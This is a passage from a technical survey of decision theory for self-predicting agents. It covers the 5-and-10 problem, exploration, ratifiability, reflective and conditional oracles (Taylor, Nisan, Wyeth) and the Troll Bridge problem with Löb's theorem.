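| **Row: middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Row: high** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both players choosing low, both choosing middle and both choosing high are all equilibria. Suppose Row expects Column to choose high but allows a small chance that he slips and chooses middle. Middle and high both pay her 2 if he chooses high, but middle pays 1 more if he slips. She therefore prefers middle, and by the same reasoning so does he. Trembles also rule out low, so the only perfect equilibrium is both choosing middle, which pays each player 1, although both choosing high would pay each 2. When the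 agent chooses between the two bills, a small chance of taking each one can only improve its estimates, because a bill's value doesn't depend on anyone else's mistakes.

Selten's test treats a tremble as an error, which a player would avoid if it could. According to *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, an equilibrium that fails the test can't be a good prediction under any theory of "improbable, but not impossible" imperfect choice. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* instead justifies perfect equilibrium by the preferences of rational players. On a lexicographic approach, a player has a main belief about what the others will do and a secondary belief that it uses only to break ties. Row can then be sure, for practical purposes, that Column will press red, and still prefer green because her secondary belief allows for his pressing it. Nobody has to make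 a mistake. Like an infinitesimal probability, though, a secondary belief never gives anyone experience of the neglected action. (Conditional oracles, a device that some researchers have proposed for agents that reason about programs like themselves, are a relative of Selten's construction.)

In games with several moves, Selten's players do have to allow for their own trembles. Suppose a player can take $10 now or move on to a second choice between $10 and nothing. If she mistakenly picks nothing 1% of the time at the second choice, moving on is worth $9.90 on average, so she should take the money now. She is uncertain about her own later act, but the usual version of Levi's thesis allows an agent to assign probabilities to later acts.

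### False beliefs that nobody tests

Aumann and Brandenburger's players reach equilibrium through what they know about each other. *Epistemic game theory*, a chapter in the *Handbook of game theory*, finds the assumptions behind such results too strong to justify Nash equilibrium in most cases, and suggests that learning may justify it better. But players who learn from experience see only what actually happens, which may not be enough for them to reach a Nash equilibrium.

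In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a weaker condition called self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs must be correct about everything the player observes during play. They may be wrong about what would happen at points that play never reaches. For example, an employee may never ask for a raise because she is sure her manager would fire her, when he would in fact agree. Because she never asks, she observes nothing that contradicts her belief.

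The agent stuck on the $5 bill is in the same position, with the universe in place of the manager. A player in such an equilibrium can be certain of its own action and of what every other action would bring, and be wrong only about the results of actions it doesn't take.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies a similar trap for a single agent that may have the wrong theory of cause and effect. In a steady state of the model, the agent takes the action that is best according to its beliefs, and what it then observes gives it no reason to change those beliefs.

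In one of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual every day before dawn because it believes that the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe thinks a morning with the ritual is worth 9 and a morning without it is worth 0. The sun rises every day, as the tribe expects. It would also rise without the ritual, but the tribe never finds this out. The agents in this model care about the future and will give up some reward now for useful information. But the tribe is certain of its theory, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping the ritual.

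Acting on a different false theory leads the agent to abandon it. A colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting a payoff of −1 instead of the −2 he would get without the bounty. The local people start breeding cobras, many of the snakes escape, and his payoff turns out to be −5. He can't explain this with his old theory, so he gives it up and withdraws the bounty. Here, unlike in the previous case, acting on the false theory also tests it. Similarly, the agent tests a false value for the $10 bill only if that value is too high.

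Halpern and colleagues also specify what the agent would believe after observing something it had given probability 0. If the tribe ever skipped the ritual and saw the sun rise, it would adopt the correct theory at once. Its beliefs about this event are therefore well defined and sensible, but they have no effect because the event never happens. A chicken rule that never triggers would likewise leave the tribe's theory untested.

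Trying every action doesn't guarantee correct beliefs either. In a third example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, left and right, which each succeed half the time. The agent is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but it doesn't know which. While it favors right, it sees right succeed half the time and concludes that left is better. It then switches to left, sees the same success rate and eventually switches back. It keeps switching forever, because it never considers the possibility that both actions succeed half the time.

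An agent could have its own reason to explore if it suspected its theories were incomplete. Halpern and colleagues add a version in which the agent estimates how likely each action is to surprise it and how valuable a surprise would be. This agent may try the $10 bill without a rule forcing it to. But it does so only if it values the chance of a surprise more than the $5 it can count on, so an agent content with $5 may never try.

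### Knowing the mixture but not the draw

Richard Jeffrey called a choice *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent knows it has made that choice. This test is hard to apply for an agent that values actions by conditioning on them. If the agent is certain that it has chosen the $5 bill, the value it calculates for the $10 bill is 0/0. A mixed strategy avoids this problem by separating the decision from the act. The agent decides on a set of probabilities and a random draw then determines the act, so the agent can know its decision without knowing its act.

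In Gibbard's example, which has no opponent, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless about smoking. The higher the probability with which a person chooses to smoke, the more likely she is to have the gene. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of having the gene equals the probability p of smoking, and that smoking has a benefit of 1 but does an average harm of 4 to someone with the gene. Smoking is then worth 1 − 4p and abstaining is worth 0. If she knows she will smoke with probability 1/4, she is indifferent, so that mixture is ratifiable. Her choice of p is evidence about the gene, but the result of the random draw adds no further evidence, because it depends only on p and chance.

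Demski has used this separation to study when evidential and causal decision theory agree. His agent knows which mixture it has chosen, and only that mixture influences which action it draws. It must give every action a probability of at least epsilon, and may give more only to actions with the highest expected utility. Under these conditions, the two theories allow exactly the same mixtures, because the draw gives the agent no further evidence about what led it to choose the mixture, and the theories disagree about that evidence.

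With the two bills and a minimum probability of 1% for each, only the mixture that takes the $10 with probability 0.99 passes Demski's test. Suppose the agent knows that it takes the $5 with probability 0.99 instead. If it also knows how the universe pays out, it still values the $10 correctly, so the test allows the $5 only the minimum probability and this mixture fails. An agent with the passing mixture knows both probabilities exactly but is still uncertain which bill it will take.

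Demski notes that only the evidential agent needs the minimum probability, which keeps its conditional expectations defined. He suspects that a fixed minimum may not be necessary for the argument, and that keeping every probability positive might be enough, even if some approach zero.

Exploration has a different role for an agent that learns values from rewards: the usual learning methods need endless exploration to get accurate estimates of every action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In these environments, the reward may depend on the agent's probabilities as well as on its act. Suppose the agent's probabilities settle, its estimates become accurate for every action, and it ends up choosing only among the actions it values most. They prove that its choice is then *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that no action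 would do better, given those probabilities, than the ones it takes. If the estimates are accurate only for the actions the agent keeps taking, the theorem guarantees only *weak ratifiability*, meaning that the actions it takes are all equally good.

Weak ratifiability sets no condition on the actions the agent doesn't take, so any strategy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including always taking the $5. Like the employee, an agent that always takes the $5 observes nothing that contradicts its beliefs. Always taking the $5 isn't strongly ratifiable, because the $10 would pay more.

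The stronger condition can lead to a worse result when someone predicts the agent's probabilities. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box. For any fixed p, taking one box pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5, so always taking both is the only strongly ratifiable strategy. That strategy earns 5, whereas always taking one box, which is only weakly ratifiable, earns 10. Demski's agent faces a similar loss if the predictor can foresee its mixture but not its draw, because the agent already knows the mixture and so no longer treats its draw as evidence about what the box contains.

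An agent that values its actions by conditioning may therefore know its own program, its preferences and the exact probability of each action, as long as none is 0. While it is still comparing its options, it must not know the draw or anything that would let it work out the draw. A pure strategy involves no draw, so an agent that knows it is following one also knows its act. Row can look at her coin as soon as it lands because she gets the values of heads and tails from the rules of the game. An agent that has to condition must compare the two bills before it looks. If it compares them after looking, the value of the bill it isn't taking is again 0/0.

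## Reflective-oracle agents that are certain of their choice

In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018), Jessica Taylor describes an evidential agent that gives taking the $5 a probability of exactly 0 and still compares the two bills correctly. An agent that evaluates its actions by conditioning on them seems to need a positive probability for each while it compares them, but Taylor's agent avoids this by using a modified reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same device.

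### How an oracle can answer questions about its own users

An agent could try to predict itself by running its own program, but the copy would run another copy, and so on without end. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it covers only ordinary programs and can't in general predict a program that consults it. A device that gave a definite answer to every question about such programs would run into a version of the liar paradox, because a program could do the opposite of what the device predicted, as in Nesov's argument from the halting problem.

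*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the paradox by letting the oracle answer at random in one case. Each question names a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a threshold p. The oracle answers 1 if M's probability of returning 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer at random, with any probabilities.

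A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so x would be 1 and the program would never return 1, which is a contradiction. Assuming that 1 − x is below one half leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the program returns 1 half the time.

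Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle is consistent for all programs and thresholds at once. Their proof starts from a guess about how the oracle answers and what every program does, then works out which answers would be correct if the guess were true. For the liar program, the correct answer is 1 if the guess is below one half, 0 if it is above, and any value from 0 to 1 if it is exactly one half. A graph of the correct value against the guess has a vertical segment at one half instead of a gap, so it must cross the diagonal, where the two agree. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees a crossing for all the programs together. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, the graph would have a gap and might not cross the diagonal.

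The same paper uses the oracle to build causal agents. Such an agent has a program that computes what each action would cause, so it never conditions on its own action. Choosing between $20 and $15, it takes the $20 with certainty, and this certainty does it no harm. When several of these agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the oracle has to answer each player's question at random with probability one half, because any other odds would make it wrong about at least one player. The requirement that the oracle be right about both players gives Row a reason to pick exactly one half, which she didn't have on her own.

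### Two consistent outcomes

An evidential agent needs to know the value of each bill given that it takes that bill. It can get this from an ordinary reflective oracle. For the $10 bill, it asks about a program that runs the universe repeatedly until the agent takes the $10, then returns the payoff of that run. If the agent has any chance of taking the $10, the program eventually stops and the oracle gives the right value.

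If the agent never takes the $10, the program runs forever. Fallenstein and colleagues extend their oracle to such programs, but only require it to treat the program as returning 1 with some probability between the chance that it really returns 1 and the chance that it doesn't return 0. For a program that never stops, these bounds are 0 and 1, so the oracle can give any answer. Taylor suspected that this was true of conditional questions but had not checked.

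The table goes through the possibilities for an agent that takes whichever bill has the higher value.

| Probability of taking the $10 | Value of the $5 | Value of the $10 | What the agent then does | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | arbitrary, say $0 | takes the $5 | yes |
| 0.000001 | $5 | $10 | takes the $10 | no |
| 0.5 | $5 | $10 | takes the $10 | no |
| 1 | arbitrary, say $0 | $10 | takes the $10 | yes |

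The agent can therefore always take the $10 and believe that taking the $5 would be worse, or always take the $5 and believe that taking the $10 would be worse. The oracle is correct in both cases.

Taylor noticed that the bad outcome is extremely unstable. If the agent has even a tiny chance of taking the $10, it values both bills correctly and takes the $10 every time. Her construction uses this instability to exclude the bad outcome without giving the agent any chance of taking the wrong bill.

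### Conditional oracles

Taylor works with a finite set of programs that always stop and return 0 or 1. Three programs are enough for the two bills. The agent, A, returns 1 to take the $10 and 0 to take the $5. A second program, N, returns the opposite of A. The universe, U, returns 1 for a win if A takes the $10, and 0 for a loss if it takes the $5. (A universe can represent payoffs in between by returning 1 with an intermediate probability.)

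A conditional oracle is a list of answers to every question of the form "is program m₁ more likely to return 1, given that n₁ returns 1, than m₂ is, given that n₂ returns 1?" With three programs there are 3⁴ = 81 such questions, so there are 2⁸¹ possible lists. The list is drawn at random from a probability distribution Q, and all the programs then consult that same list. Q is *fully mixed* if every possible list has a positive probability.

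The agent asks only whether U is more likely to return 1 given A than given N. It takes the $10 if the answer is 1.

The next step is to define correct answers. Suppose one distribution, Q, determines how the programs behave, and another, Q′, supplies answers to questions about that behavior. Q′ answers correctly about Q if it answers 1 with certainty whenever

P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1) > P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1),

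and 0 with certainty whenever the inequality is reversed, with all probabilities computed under Q. This is an ordinary comparison of two conditional probabilities, multiplied out to avoid division. If either condition has probability 0, both sides are 0 and Q′ may give any answer.

It is therefore not enough to ask for a distribution that answers correctly about itself. One under which the agent always takes the $5 would qualify. Taylor adds a limit condition, under which Q *leads to* Q′ if there are

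1. fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, ... that approach Q, and
2. distributions Q′₁, Q′₂, Q′₃, ... that approach Q′, where each Q′ᵢ answers correctly about Qᵢ.

For technical reasons, Q also leads to any weighted average of the distributions it reaches in this way. A distribution is *reflective* if it leads to itself. Its answers about an action with probability 0 must then come from correct answers about nearby distributions that give the action a positive probability.

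Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists. For any distribution Q, she mixes in a shrinking share of some fully mixed distribution to get a sequence of fully mixed distributions that approaches Q. For each distribution in this sequence, some distribution answers correctly about it. These answering distributions all lie in a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of them converges to a limit, and Q leads to that limit. Every distribution therefore leads to at least one distribution. The averaging makes the set of results convex, and Taylor shows that the set also contains its own limits, so by Kakutani's theorem some distribution leads to itself.

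The proof that the agent takes the $10 starts with a fully mixed distribution. Under such a distribution, some of the possible lists give the answer 1 to the agent's question and others give 0, so the agent takes the $10 with some probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Its win rate is 1 when it takes the $10 and 0 when it takes the $5. In the multiplied form, the left side is p × (1 − p), which is positive, and the right side is 0. Any distribution that answers correctly about a fully mixed one must therefore answer 1 with certainty, and so must limits and weighted averages of such distributions. A reflective distribution is one of these limits or averages, so under it the agent takes the $10 with probability 1.

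Taylor knew of three earlier ways to solve the 5-and-10 problem, all relying on some account of what would happen if the agent took the other bill. The table compares them with hers.

| Approach | Where the agent takes the bill that it doesn't really take |
|---|---|
| Causal counterfactuals | A world in which something like magic forces the action |
| Proof-based agents | A model in which false statements hold, for example that PA is inconsistent |
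| Exploration | A possible world to which the agent gives a small positive probability |
| Conditional oracles | A distribution close to the real one, under which the agent errs with a very small probability |

She counts optimistic starting estimates as a type of exploration, and compares her own approach to trembling-hand perfection in game theory.

### What is left of the requirement

Taylor's agent assigns probability 0 to taking the $5 when it chooses, and it chooses well. This refutes the claim that an agent which conditions on its actions must give each of them a positive probability at the moment of choice. The agent could even learn the theorem that predicts its choice, because the proof doesn't assume that the agent is ignorant of the theorem, and the agent acts only on the oracle's answer. Slepnev's agent is different, because its formal system can't prove which action it will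 take.

An agent that is certain of its choice must still meet a weaker requirement. When an action has probability 0, its value must be the limit of the values it has in nearby states where its probability is positive. One reader of the post described the oracle as always right, but also "a limit of black boxes that are slightly wrong." Rabinowicz's account of beliefs with gaps led to a similar requirement, that someone completing the agent's beliefs use positive probabilities for its actions. The agent itself can therefore be certain, but the rule that determines its conditional beliefs still depends on states in which it is uncertain.

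Taylor concedes a drawback in the discussion, which is that the nearby distributions are not reflective. In them the agent sometimes takes the $5, but if it had correct answers about those distributions, it would always take the $10. The agent therefore values the $5 using states that couldn't accurately describe it.

The theorem also depends on the oracle's perfect accuracy. If p is one in a million, the left side of the comparison is about 0.000001 and the right side is 0. The oracle detects this difference however small it is. A logical inductor with an error of 0.00001 could easily get the comparison backwards, so the result doesn't show that an agent that learns from experience can do without exploration. Taylor lists combining her approach with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

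The same reader asked whether a chicken rule could work instead, where the agent takes any action that its world model gives probability 0. Taylor replied that oracle-based models can't in general determine whether a probability is exactly 0, because an agent could take an action if and only if its probability is 0.

With an ordinary reflective oracle, such a chicken rule would have no effect. Suppose an agent takes the $5 unless the oracle reports that the agent's probability of taking the $10 is no higher than 0. That probability can't be positive, because the oracle would then always report that it is above 0, and the agent would never take the $10. So the probability is 0, and by definition the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold. But here it must always report "above 0", because any chance of the other answer would make the probability positive. The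 agent therefore always takes the $5.

With a threshold of 1%, the rule works. If the agent's probability of taking the $10 were below 1%, the oracle would report this and the agent would always take the $10. If it were above 1%, the agent would never take it. The probability must therefore be exactly 1%, and the oracle's random answers make it so. In this setting, epsilon-chicken produces epsilon-exploration without a separate coin flip, while the chicken rule for probability 0 gives no protection.

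### Choices made in several steps

Taylor's agent compares only two actions at a time. To handle three or more, she splits the agent into a chain of stages. The first stage either takes the first action or passes control to the second, and so on. She gave an example with bills of $5, $10 and $15 in which the chain chooses correctly, but later found a case in which it fails.

In that case, the first stage chooses between getting nothing and passing control, and the second stage chooses between $5 and $10. The best result is for the first stage to pass and the second to take the $10. But there is also a reflective distribution in which the first stage passes and the second always takes the $5.

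This happens because both stages consult the same list of answers, so their choices can be correlated. Suppose that in a nearby distribution the second stage picks the $10 in 1% of cases, and that in 80% of those cases the first stage has already chosen nothing. When the second stage picks the $10, the agent receives $10 only 20% of the time, an average of $2. When it picks the $5, the agent nearly always receives $5, so the second stage prefers the $5. As the 1% shrinks to zero, the 80% can stay the same, so the second stage still avoids the $10 because of a case that never happens. Taylor describes this as an irrational threat that matters even though its probability is 0.

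Giving every action a positive probability in the nearby states is therefore not sufficient. The agent can still misjudge an action if the rare cases where it takes that action differ from the usual ones in other ways, as with the agent that takes its best action only after cosmic rays have damaged it. Taylor's definition allows any sequence of fully mixed distributions, including those with misleading correlations. In the simple two-bill problem, no correlation can mislead the agent, because its payoff depends only on the bill it takes.

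Taylor suggested an oracle that can give more than two different answers, so that the agent could compare all its actions at once. A reader proposed a similar oracle that returns the action with the highest conditional win rate. Either oracle would remove the distrust between stages of a single choice. Taylor still considered the problem serious for decisions that are actually made in sequence and for games in which several players share a payoff.

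The limit condition also allows several outcomes in games between such agents. Suppose two of them play a prisoner's dilemma that pays each $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In some distributions near mutual cooperation, when one player defects, the other usually does too. Defecting is then worth about $1 and cooperating about $3, so both players cooperate. In some distributions near mutual defection, a player who cooperates usually does so alone, so both players defect.

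The post left open whether these agents have any general guarantee of good results, even when they act alone. It also left open whether reflective distributions exist for infinitely many programs, as ordinary reflective oracles do, and whether problems that punish exploration, such as Troll Bridge, could make these agents fail.

### Remembering the world and forgetting the exploration

Nisan proposed a different source for the values of untaken actions. In the test from Nisan's *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, the agent starts with accurate beliefs about itself, but conditioning on its observation leaves some actions with probability 0. Nisan later used reflective oracles to define an agent that uses the observation and can still value those actions.

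Suppose a coin decides which of two envelopes holds $10 and which holds $5. The agent chooses freely 98% of the time, and exploration forces it to take the left envelope 1% of the time and the right envelope 1% of the time. It receives a code word that stands for both the position of the $10 and whether exploration will occur. If the code word means "the $10 is on the left, no exploration" and the agent conditions on both facts, it can work out that it will take the left envelope, so the value of taking the right one is 0/0.

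Nisan's agent values its options in three steps.

1. It uses the code word to work out where the $10 is.
2. It keeps this information but returns to its earlier beliefs about whether it will explore.
3. It conditions on taking each envelope.

In the third step, taking the right envelope again has a probability of about 1%, and it pays $5 in all those cases. The agent values the left envelope at $10 and the right at $5, so it takes the left. This works because the position of the $10 is independent of whether the agent explores, so the agent can forget whether it is exploring and still remember where the $10 is.

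The agent doesn't know the code in advance. It knows from its starting beliefs which code words go with exploration, but it has to guess which of them describe the same arrangement of envelopes. It picks the guess with the highest expected payoff, and its accurate starting beliefs keep this from becoming wishful thinking. Suppose a mistaken guess pairs the current code word with exploratory rounds in which the right envelope held the $10, so that the right envelope looks as if it were worth $10. If the agent took it for that reason, it would get $5 on nearly all occasions when it saw this code word, and its starting beliefs would reflect this. The estimate would fall to (0.01 × $10 + 0.98 × $5)/0.99, or about $5.05, and the correct guess would have a higher expected payoff. Nisan proved that the agent gets the highest expected payoff possible for an agent that has to explore at the given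 rate.

Nisan's agent and Taylor's can both be certain of their action when they take it, because each evaluates the alternative using beliefs other than the ones it holds at that moment. Taylor's agent uses hypothetical beliefs that it never holds. Nisan's agent uses the beliefs it held before the observation, which are accurate only because it actually explores, taking the worse envelope 1% of the time.

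### Universal agents that predict themselves

Recent work on the theoretical agent AIXI has produced versions that also predict their own actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents with beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. These agents choose evidentially. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because it treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate.

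An agent like this can predict itself well only if its hypotheses include its own way of choosing. This is hard because an agent that considers every hypothesis of some type tends to be too complicated to be one of them. Reflective oracles remove this obstacle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They apply this class to an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

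These agents avoid dividing by zero because their starting beliefs are broad. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers an agent that reads its own source code and becomes sure of its future decisions. Its beliefs give every finite sequence of actions and observations a nonzero probability, so every conditional value is defined. The same is true of the agents that Meulemans and colleagues build on a universal prior, because that prior gives some weight to every computable universe, and any finite sequence occurs in one of them. An agent with a narrower set of hypotheses can still end up with 0/0.

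However, this protection is weak. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, derives it from the fact that the hypotheses include a fair coin. If the coin has weight w, a sequence of n binary digits has a probability of at least w/2ⁿ. This bound is always positive, but it halves with every digit. An agent that has taken the $5 a thousand times can therefore assign an extremely small probability to taking the $10. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero.

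A defined value may also be badly wrong. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure of a hypothesis under which each bill pays its face value and the agent always takes the $5. Conditioning on taking the $10 rules out this hypothesis, so the value of the $10 depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. Suppose that under the remaining hypotheses the agent takes each bill half the time, and that three quarters of their weight is on universes where the $10 bill is worthless. The agent then values the $10 at $2.50 and takes the $5, as its favored hypothesis predicts.

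Taylor's instability argument doesn't help here. If the favored hypothesis gave the agent a 1-in-10,000 chance of taking the $10, the expected value of taking it would rise only to about $3.75, and the agent would still take the $5. A 1-in-1,000 chance would raise it to about $7.50, and the agent would switch. Once an agent is unsure how the universe works, an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about its own action is no longer enough.

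Better prediction doesn't solve the problem either. Kusum proves that a universal predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence, such as how labels depend on inputs, even if no computable process generates the inputs. If the inputs are an agent's actions and the labels are its payoffs, the predictor learns the payoffs of the choices the agent actually makes. For a rule that a 20-digit program can specify (leaving aside a fixed overhead), the predictor can give the true payoff a probability of one half or less at most 20 times. But this bound counts only predictions about payoffs that occur. If the agent never takes the $10, the predictor can stay wrong about that bill forever without adding to the count.

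Wyeth obtains correct values for all actions by assuming that something outside the agent's control always has a fixed chance of replacing its chosen action with any other. He admits in a footnote to "smuggling in a free exploration rate" this way.

He also tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is almost certain of the truth about both its environment and its own way of choosing. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it wouldn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. For example, the agent with the 99.9% belief takes the $5 even though it is almost certain of the truth about the bills and about itself.

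In a related example about later choices, an agent on an island would like to reach another island, but would rather stay than drown. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Wyeth's agent plans only one step ahead and treats its later actions as uncertain, so it may never jump and never find out that it would swim. If reaching the other island is worth 10, staying 5 and drowning 0, the agent jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim.

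An agent that planned its whole route could decide to jump and then swim. But Wyeth has a reason for not building in the assumption that the agent will always carry out its plans. A robot cleaning up a nuclear site might enter rooms where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. With this assumption, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time expecting to behave properly.

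## Errors caused by enforced self-uncertainty

Taylor left open whether problems that punish exploration could make her agents fail. The problem she had in mind, Troll Bridge, also affects agents that follow the chicken rule. The rule helps them avoid the spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem, but in Troll Bridge a different proof, which depends on the rule itself, misleads them.

### The troll and the bridge

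An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth +10, an explosion −10, and staying 0. In the first version in Demski's *Troll Bridge*, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. A proof-based agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that crossing is safe, and Demski doesn't fault it for staying. But he objects that the agent also proves that crossing would cause an explosion, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

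The probabilistic version is a more serious problem because its agent should be able to weigh risks. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything PA refutes and follows three rules.

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

The first two rules are the chicken rule applied to probabilities. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses under rule 1. If PA is sound and the agent assigns a positive probability to everything PA hasn't refuted, rule 1 never triggers, so the agent could cross under rule 3 and collect +10.

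Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". PA can reason as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It crosses under rule 1 or rule 3, since rule 2 only makes it stay.
4. Rule 3 is impossible. Because PA proves X, the agent gives probability 0 to crossing with any other result, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0.
5. The agent therefore crosses under rule 1, the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
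6. So if PA proves X, then X is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays. X is true only because the agent doesn't cross, which makes it a spurious counterfactual. Slepnev's agent avoids such statements because its system can also prove the correct value. PA can't do that here, because to prove that crossing brings +10, it would have to rule out that the agent crosses under rule 1.

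The size of the penalty makes no difference, because line 4 only requires an explosion to be worse than staying. Even with a penalty of 0.000001, the agent stays, because it is certain of an explosion given that it crosses, however unlikely it thinks rule 1 is to trigger. An agent less than 99.99999% sure of an explosion would cross. If an explosion instead brought a gain of 0.000001, both possible results of crossing would be better than staying, so the agent would cross without an explosion and get 10 instead of nothing.

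A reader objected that the proof-based version depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that the troll can change along with the agent. For example, if the probabilistic agent crosses when there is a tie, the proof works again with a troll that also blows up the bridge after a tie.

Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so must have proved its own consistency. Since only an inconsistent system can do that, the reader concluded, the bridge will blow up. Another pointed out that an onlooker who knows the program and sees the agent start to cross would be right to conclude this, but that the agent shouldn't use it to decide.

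Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Demski later conceded that a move that looks foolish on independent grounds can be evidence of foolish moves to come, but he still objected to judging a move foolish only because one would expect mistakes after it. The probabilistic agent reasons in this circular way, since it has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish. Demski also likened the problem to one where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, with a flaw in the agent's logic taking the place of the gene.

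### Models in which arithmetic is inconsistent

Fallenstein found a similar error in a variant of the 5-and-10 problem and traced the source of the false value. The $5 bill always pays $5. The $10 bill pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. Since PA proves only true statements, an agent that takes the $10 bill always gets $10, yet a proof-based agent takes the $5.

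The agent's search order has the same effect as the chicken rule. As with Slepnev's agent, for each bill, PA has at least one model in which the agent takes it. The agent values a bill by what the bill pays in all such models. But in this problem, the agent takes the $10 only in models in which PA proves that it won't. The $10 bill pays nothing in those models, so the agent concludes that the bill is worthless.

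These models are strange because PA seems inconsistent in them. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, it also proves that it has proved this. From the agent's program, it can then prove that the agent does take the $10, which is a contradiction. Such models exist because PA, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so adding "PA is inconsistent" to its axioms creates no contradiction. These models also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and one of these encodes a supposed proof of a contradiction. Nobody could write this proof down, because its number of steps would be larger than any ordinary number.

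In the plain 5-and-10 problem, judging a bill by such models is harmless because each bill pays its face value in every model. It is harmful when the payoff depends on whether the agent's action is provable, as with Fallenstein's $10 bill. In Troll Bridge, too, the agent assigns a positive probability to crossing, but only in situations where the chicken rule makes it cross. Although it is uncertain of its own choice, it can't consider what would happen if it crossed for a good reason.

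Fallenstein worried about the lack of any warning, though he didn't think a failure on one artificial problem mattered much by itself. If the payoffs had depended only on whether PA is consistent, the agent would have found no proof of a payoff for either action, and nobody would have expected it to choose well. Here PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill, which normally means that the agent can rely on those payoffs. The proof covers only agents that reason in PA, but one can build a similar problem for a stronger system.

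### A learner that stops crossing

The agent cannot easily correct the false value by trying the bridge. Demski's troll for exploring agents blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses in order to explore, since exploration is also a bad reason to cross.

Suppose the agent explores on 2% of rounds by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and initially believes that crossing is good. It then crosses safely on 98% of rounds, sets off an explosion on 1% and stays put on 1%, for an average of 9.7 per round. About 99 of every 100 crossings are safe, so its experience supports crossing.

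At some point, however, the agent proves that crossing on the current round brings −10. If it has such a proof, it crosses only to explore or because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up in both cases. Having the proof would therefore make its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent stops crossing except to explore, and its average falls to −0.1. Its earlier safe crossings don't refute the proof, which applies only to rounds late enough for the agent to have found it. Every later crossing ends in an explosion, which is consistent with the proof.

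One reader doubted that this would happen to an agent with limited time, since the agent might cross before finding any such proof. Demski replied that Löb's theorem has versions for limited proof searches, though they need extra assumptions. He also claims the argument works for agents built on logical inductors, but omits the proof.

*passing troll bridge* (2018) examines which logical inductors would stop crossing. If the inductor gives probability 1 to a statement as soon as it has a proof, the agent probably stops. With the standard version, the agent may also stop. Suppose a rich trader, called the enforcer, keeps the estimated value of crossing high. If a proof appears that crossing causes an explosion, other traders can bet on this without risk. The standard rules put no limit on such bets, so these traders can outspend the enforcer. The agent then believes the proof and stops crossing,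 which is the step Löb's theorem needs.

The post avoids this by limiting how many shares a trader can buy at once, in proportion to its funds. The enforcer can then outbid the traders who rely on the proof, so the agent would keep crossing even if it saw one. The existence of a proof therefore no longer implies its conclusion, and Löb's theorem no longer yields a proof. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because it brings proved statements to probability 1 so slowly that some traders can exploit it, but the post argues that it keeps all the useful properties proved for logical inductors. The post calls the construction "horribly hacky", and the result also depends on an unproven claim that a rich enough enforcer is very unlikely to lose its lead.

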